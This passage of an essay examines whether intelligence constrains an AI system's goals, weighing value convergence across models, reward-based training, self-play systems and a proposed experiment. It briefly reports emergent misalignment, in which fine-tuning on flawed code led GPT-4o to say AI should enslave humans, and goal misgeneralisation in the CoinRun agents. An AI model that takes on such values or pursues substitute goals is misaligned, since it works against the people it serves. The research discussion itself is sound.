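If intelligence constrained goals, more capable models might come to hold similar values. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) report such a trend in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes and used the choices to score each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently, and their scores were more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) mentions a later Center for AI Safety project in which different models ranked things in the world almost identically.

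The method may exaggerate the agreement because it forces models to choose even when they have no preference, and models with similar training may break ties in similar ways. *The One-Word Census* documents conformity across 105 models even in one-word answers, and cites research showing that models trained to follow instructions can't choose at random when asked to.

Agreement also varies with the subject. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the preferences that models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters expressed on topics such as travel destinations, and found almost no agreement between the sizes. The result shows that larger models don't simply refine the preferences of smaller ones, but it doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, because it concerns tastes rather than moral values.

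Suppose that the agreement on values is real. It could still come from shared text. Imagine that each model's score for an outcome is the sum of two parts, the attitude expressed in the training text and an error peculiar to that model. If the attitudes vary across outcomes with a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of v, the correlation between two models' scores is

1 / (1 + v)

The correlation is 0.5 for weak models (v = 1) and 0.91 for stronger models that reproduce the text more accurately (v = 0.1). The models' values converge as capability grows, but intelligence does not favour these values over others. If the text had expressed the opposite attitudes, the models would have converged just as closely on those.

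Agreement is therefore likely whether or not intelligence constrains goals. Suppose its probability is 0.95 if intelligence does constrain them and 0.85 if it doesn't. With these invented figures, seeing agreement would raise someone's confidence that intelligence constrains goals from 50% to only about 53%. Agreement among twenty models also wouldn't count as twenty separate observations, because developers train them on overlapping text, often including text written by earlier models, and then steer them towards similar standards of conduct. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) makes the related point that models' internal representations may converge because the models share failures, not because the representations are accurate.

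Emergent misalignment is evidence against the idea that intelligence holds these values in place. A few thousand training examples changed the values GPT-4o expressed, and it did not have to become less intelligent first. A defender of the idea could reply that it applies only to models more intelligent than GPT-4o, or that GPT-4o's old values might return if it had a chance to reflect. Testing the first reply would require equally capable models trained on text with very different values. If those models came to agree as they grew more capable, shared training text could not explain the agreement.

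## From narrow agents to general systems

The language models rewarded for bad behaviour have broad skills, but they learned those skills, and much of their behaviour, from human text. The agents trained from scratch on varied rewards learned nothing from human text, but each can act in only one kind of maze, game or simulated body. A critic can therefore accept every result so far and still doubt that a generally intelligent system could have an arbitrary goal.

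### Showell's engineering question

In the online essay *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Showell turns this doubt into a question for developers. Showell picks a goal and asks whether anyone could realistically build a general intelligence that has it, whereas in this debate people usually assume that a general intelligence exists and ask which goals it could have.

Showell thinks the record so far suggests that training on narrow goals does not produce general intelligence. Researchers have trained models on such goals since the early days of reinforcement learning, and none has become generally intelligent. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines only model the chessboard. Training on language prediction has produced skill at more tasks than most objectives have, but Showell says that language models still do poorly at understanding images and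 acting in physical environments. Showell treats each failure as evidence, usually weak, that narrow training signals are "too impoverished" to produce highly general skill. Enormous amounts of computing power might overcome this, but the question is what developers can achieve in practice.

The argument might mean either that narrow rewards teach too little, because an agent trained only on chess never has to learn anything else, or that some goals are incompatible with general skill, however a system acquires it. Only the second conclusion would count against the orthogonality thesis. If narrow rewards merely teach too little, a developer could train a general system on many tasks and then direct it at chess alone.

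A generally intelligent system can have a goal that could never produce general intelligence if used as a training reward. An agent that loses a point for every pebble it picks up can get a perfect score by doing nothing, so it would learn almost nothing from this reward. Yet a highly educated person could easily adopt the goal of never picking up a pebble.

Showell's examples are about how much narrow rewards teach, and even there Showell confuses the reward with the environment. A chess engine's world consists of a board and its pieces, so no reward in that world, whether for winning, losing or making patterns, could have taught it to cook. Language models, by contrast, gained wide-ranging skill from the very simple objective of guessing the next word, presumably because text describes so much of the world.

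### Language models at physical tasks

Showell's premise about physical tasks is out of date. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, the robot model used in BFM-Zero. On each of ten household and industrial tasks, a language model practised for five episodes and kept only its own notes and code. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes with a different room, layout and task details.

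The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. But the models' skills were very uneven. All of them walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put only five dishes in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

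Results on physical robots are also improving. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), the robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

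These results weaken Showell's case that training centred on language produces skill only in language. They don't show that language prediction alone leads to physical skill, because developers also train such models on images and many kinds of task. Some of the skill may also belong to another network. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. The results provide little evidence about incompatible goals, because people chose every task and the models complied.

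### One reward in a rich world

An agent may learn too little from chess because the board is such a limited environment, and it might learn more in a richer one. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) conjecture in *Reward is enough* that an agent that learns to maximise a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment would develop most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only needs to keep its hunger down must recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

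Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an apparently pointless reward of 1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might need to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help or build a corporation. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", which amounts to premise 1 for general agents.

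Silver and colleagues also answer the worry that a single reward provides too little information. An agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can learn to predict its future rewards and what it will observe next, and to copy what works for other agents around it.

But training may not produce every ability that an agent needs to maximize its reward. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Even the abilities that the best policy requires depend on more than the reward and the world. Suppose the pebble collector can gather 10 pebbles a minute by hand, or spend 5,000 minutes building a machine that delivers 1,000 a minute.

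| Discount per minute | Return from gathering by hand | Return from building the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10,000 | About 6,700 |
| 0.9999 | 100,000 | About 6,070,000 |

The less patient agent does best if it never learns engineering. The more patient agent would gain enormously from the machine, but it has to go 5,000 minutes without a pebble before it can discover this. Unless something else guides it, its problem resembles the combination lock, and it may gather pebbles by hand forever.

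TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the conjecture for resting on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. That is a little harsh, since Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero and other agents, but they admit that these agents' environments were far narrower than the natural world. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, points out that they list several abilities and then generalise to all of them. He asks whether reward is also enough for the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. If an agent can learn chess, another should be able to learn to design chess-learning agents, a third should be able to design that designer, and so on without end, so nobody could complete the argument by checking abilities one at a time.

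Neither objection gives a reason to think that pebbles would make a worse goal than curing disease. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) comes closer by arguing that intelligence involves weighing several conflicting objectives, and that maximising a single number won't necessarily produce this ability. If so, an agent with only one simple goal might never become generally intelligent. One could reply that the pebble collector also has conflicting objectives, because it has to divide its time between collecting pebbles, repairing its tools and keeping its helpers happy. Whether one final goal creates enough of these conflicts for general intelligence to develop is an empirical question.

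### What agents have learned without human data

Silver and Sutton, who had co-written *Reward is enough* four years earlier, acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents trained in simulations mastered many games but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Training on human data produced much broader competence, but Silver and Sutton think agents that imitate people lose the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and the amount of this experience to eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

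Board games provide the clearest evidence that agents can learn without human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began with random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. During training, it independently discovered the 12 most popular human openings. The method used almost the same settings for all three games, but it trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only one game.

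Mathematics required some human examples. Silver and Sutton report that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, tried something similar with software. A single language model plays two roles, planting bugs in real programs and repairing them. If the repairer fixes a valid bug in a fraction s of its attempts, the planter earns

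planter's reward = 1 − 1.8s

The planter receives a reward of 0.82 when one repair in ten succeeds and −0.62 when nine in ten do. It receives −0.8 if every repair succeeds or none does, so it has no reason to plant bugs that can't be repaired.

This training raised the model's scores on two tests of software repair by 10.4 and 7.8 points. Throughout training, it outperformed a model that had the same settings but learned from problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The two roles are a small example of one network learning under partly opposed rewards, although the tests measured only how well it repaired code.

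| System | What people supplied | What it learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game | Games against itself | Against Stockfish, 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses; against the shogi program Elmo, 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 formal proofs | About 100 million generated proofs | The first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
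| Self-play SWE-RL | A pretrained model and real programs | Bugs it planted and repaired | Gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points |

In all three cases a program could check the result, whether a win, a proof or a repair, and human examples proved largely replaceable. They have been harder to replace as a source of varied knowledge and behavior. Wei and colleagues think that self-play with almost no outside data can't take a model beyond what it already knows and what the rules of its environment imply. A person who could only experiment with Python would learn all its intricacies, but not the knowledge contained in real programs. Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid needed examples of human movement for a related reason, since without them it might learn only a few ways of moving.

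Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build AI without human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the approach as "no pre-training, no human data" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If this works, it would bear on the orthogonality thesis, because human text links some aims to others and an agent that had never learned from it would lack those links. But a single general agent with a single goal would show only that one more combination of competence and goal is possible.

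### Whether intelligence needs the values it grew up with

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which Francis Heylighen published in August 2026, gives a reason to think that some goals are incompatible with general skill. Heylighen starts with the number of possibilities that any intelligent system faces. A chess game with about 30 options per turn and 60 turns can go about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world has no such limit. A system that first built a neutral model of everything and then evaluated every option would never act.

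An intelligent system therefore needs some way to pick out what is relevant, and living things do this through values. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Vision concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. What an organism learns depends on what it needs. Heylighen argues that language models acquired both their sense of relevance and human values from human text. On this account, forcing a language model to care only about paperclips would bring back the impossible search and make the model less intelligent.

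One could reply that this describes only one route to intelligence. Silver and colleagues note that natural selection favoured reproductive success, but designers can choose other goals and methods, which might lead to very different forms of intelligence.

Heylighen's own example of chess supports the reply. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, or roughly 5 million in a minute, a negligible share of 4 × 10⁸⁸. Stockfish examined 70 million per second and did not win a game in their match. AlphaZero used only wins, draws and losses to learn which moves deserved attention, so a sense of relevance can come from a goal that no organism evolved to have. Its knowledge is as value-laden as an animal's, since it consists of what matters for winning. An agent whose goal was to collect pebbles would likewise know a great deal about tides. What a system knows can depend on its goal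 even if almost any goal would lead it to know a lot.

Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed problem, where computing power can achieve a lot, and that an open world requires many values at once. This may be true, but the evidence for it comes from evolved organisms and from language models trained on human text. Neither group includes a system that was trained on an alien goal and failed to become generally intelligent.

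The argument must also account for Heylighen's claim that AI systems have no goals of their own and take them from users. A model that serves many users must apply the same knowledge to many ends. Heylighen holds that human values still guide each step in the background, so the model would never propose making paperclips out of people. However, fine-tuning on flawed code caused GPT-4o to generate statements that AI should enslave humans, so those values are less secure than Heylighen suggests.

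### What carries over from small agents

The mathematical results apply to general systems wherever their assumptions hold. Goal misgeneralisation could also occur in a general system, which might learn to pursue a substitute for its reward, as the CoinRun agents did.

Success rates and rankings are less likely to carry over to general systems, since using deeper networks was enough to make the humanoid rank above the ant. Small agents also provide no evidence about whether a system's capacity to reflect, or its understanding of how developers train it, would restrict the goals it can keep.

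Differences between goals might shrink as systems become more general. Suppose each goal requires the same shared training plus some training specific to that goal, and that the specific training is 1 unit for one goal and 10 units for another.

| Shared part | Total for the easier goal | Total for the harder goal | Extra cost of the harder goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 450% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,010 | 0.9% |

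An agent that learns to move left along a corridor and one that learns to move right learn little in common beyond the corridor's layout. A general system that collects pebbles and one that cures diseases would both need language, planning and an understanding of people. Experiments with small agents would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the goal matters, if two assumptions hold. The first is that the knowledge specific to each goal doesn't grow as the system becomes more capable. The second is that pursuing either goal would lead the system to learn the shared skills, which would not be true of a system whose goal was to avoid pebbles.

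### A decisive experiment

Silver and Sutton observe that someone could in principle create many agents, each maximising a different measurable quantity, such as profit, energy consumption or exam results. Researchers could adapt this idea to test whether some goals are incompatible with general skill.

1. Build one simulated world in which tools, planning and cooperation pay off, and use it for every agent. (DeepMind's XLand is a step in this direction.)
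2. Before any training, draw 60 goals at random from a fixed set of rules for constructing goals, and add some that people would choose. Exclude goals that an agent can satisfy by doing nothing, and report how many there were.
3. Use one automatic procedure to design a teaching signal for each goal. Give it the same budget every time, and count that budget as part of the cost of training.
4. Train agents at three scales, each with ten times the computing power of the one before. Within a scale, keep the total computing power and all the settings the same.
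5. Run everything twice, starting once from random weights and once from a model pretrained on human text.
6. Measure general skill by giving every agent the same short period of extra training on the same new tasks. Otherwise an agent that cares only about pebbles might do badly because it has no reason to try.
7. Test each agent in altered worlds where its intended goal and the likely substitutes call for different behaviour. Count it as an example of a goal only if it pursues that goal there.
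8. Give some of the finished agents new goals and see how much of their skill remains, which would also test process orthogonality.

The explanations discussed above predict different results.

| Explanation | Agents that start from random weights | Agents pretrained on human text | Finished agents with new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals make little difference to general skill | Similar skill under all goals | Similar skill under all goals | Recover similar skill whatever the new goal |
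| Narrow rewards teach too little | Low general skill under all goals | High general skill under all goals | Stay skilled, even with pointless goals |
| Some goals are incompatible with general skill | The same goals lag at every scale | The same goals lag | Lose skill, or drift away from those goals |
| Human text ties skill to human aims | No disadvantage for alien goals | Alien goals lag or fail to take hold | Only the pretrained agents resist alien goals |

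The number of goals tested limits how much the experiment could show. If agents reached a set standard of skill under all 60 random goals, we could be 95% confident that they would fail under fewer than about 5% of the goals those rules can produce. If they succeeded under all of only ten goals, the failure rate could be as high as about 26% at the same confidence level. Either result would apply only to goals that the rules can produce.

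The experiment would be expensive. At three runs per combination, the 60 random goals alone would require 1,080 runs, which would cost about as much as 400 runs at the largest scale. The largest agents would therefore have to be much smaller than the leading models of their day. That is why the experiment needs several scales. A gap between goals that steadily narrows or widens as agents get larger would give some indication of what larger systems would do.

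Matching the teaching signals would probably be the hardest part, because equal budgets don't guarantee equally helpful signals. If agents with some goals lagged, the experimenters could increase the signal budget for those goals and train again. If the gap closed, weak signals would probably have been the cause. If the gap persisted at every scale, and trained agents also lost skill when they took on those goals, that would be much stronger evidence that the goals are incompatible with competence than anything in Showell's record of narrow systems.
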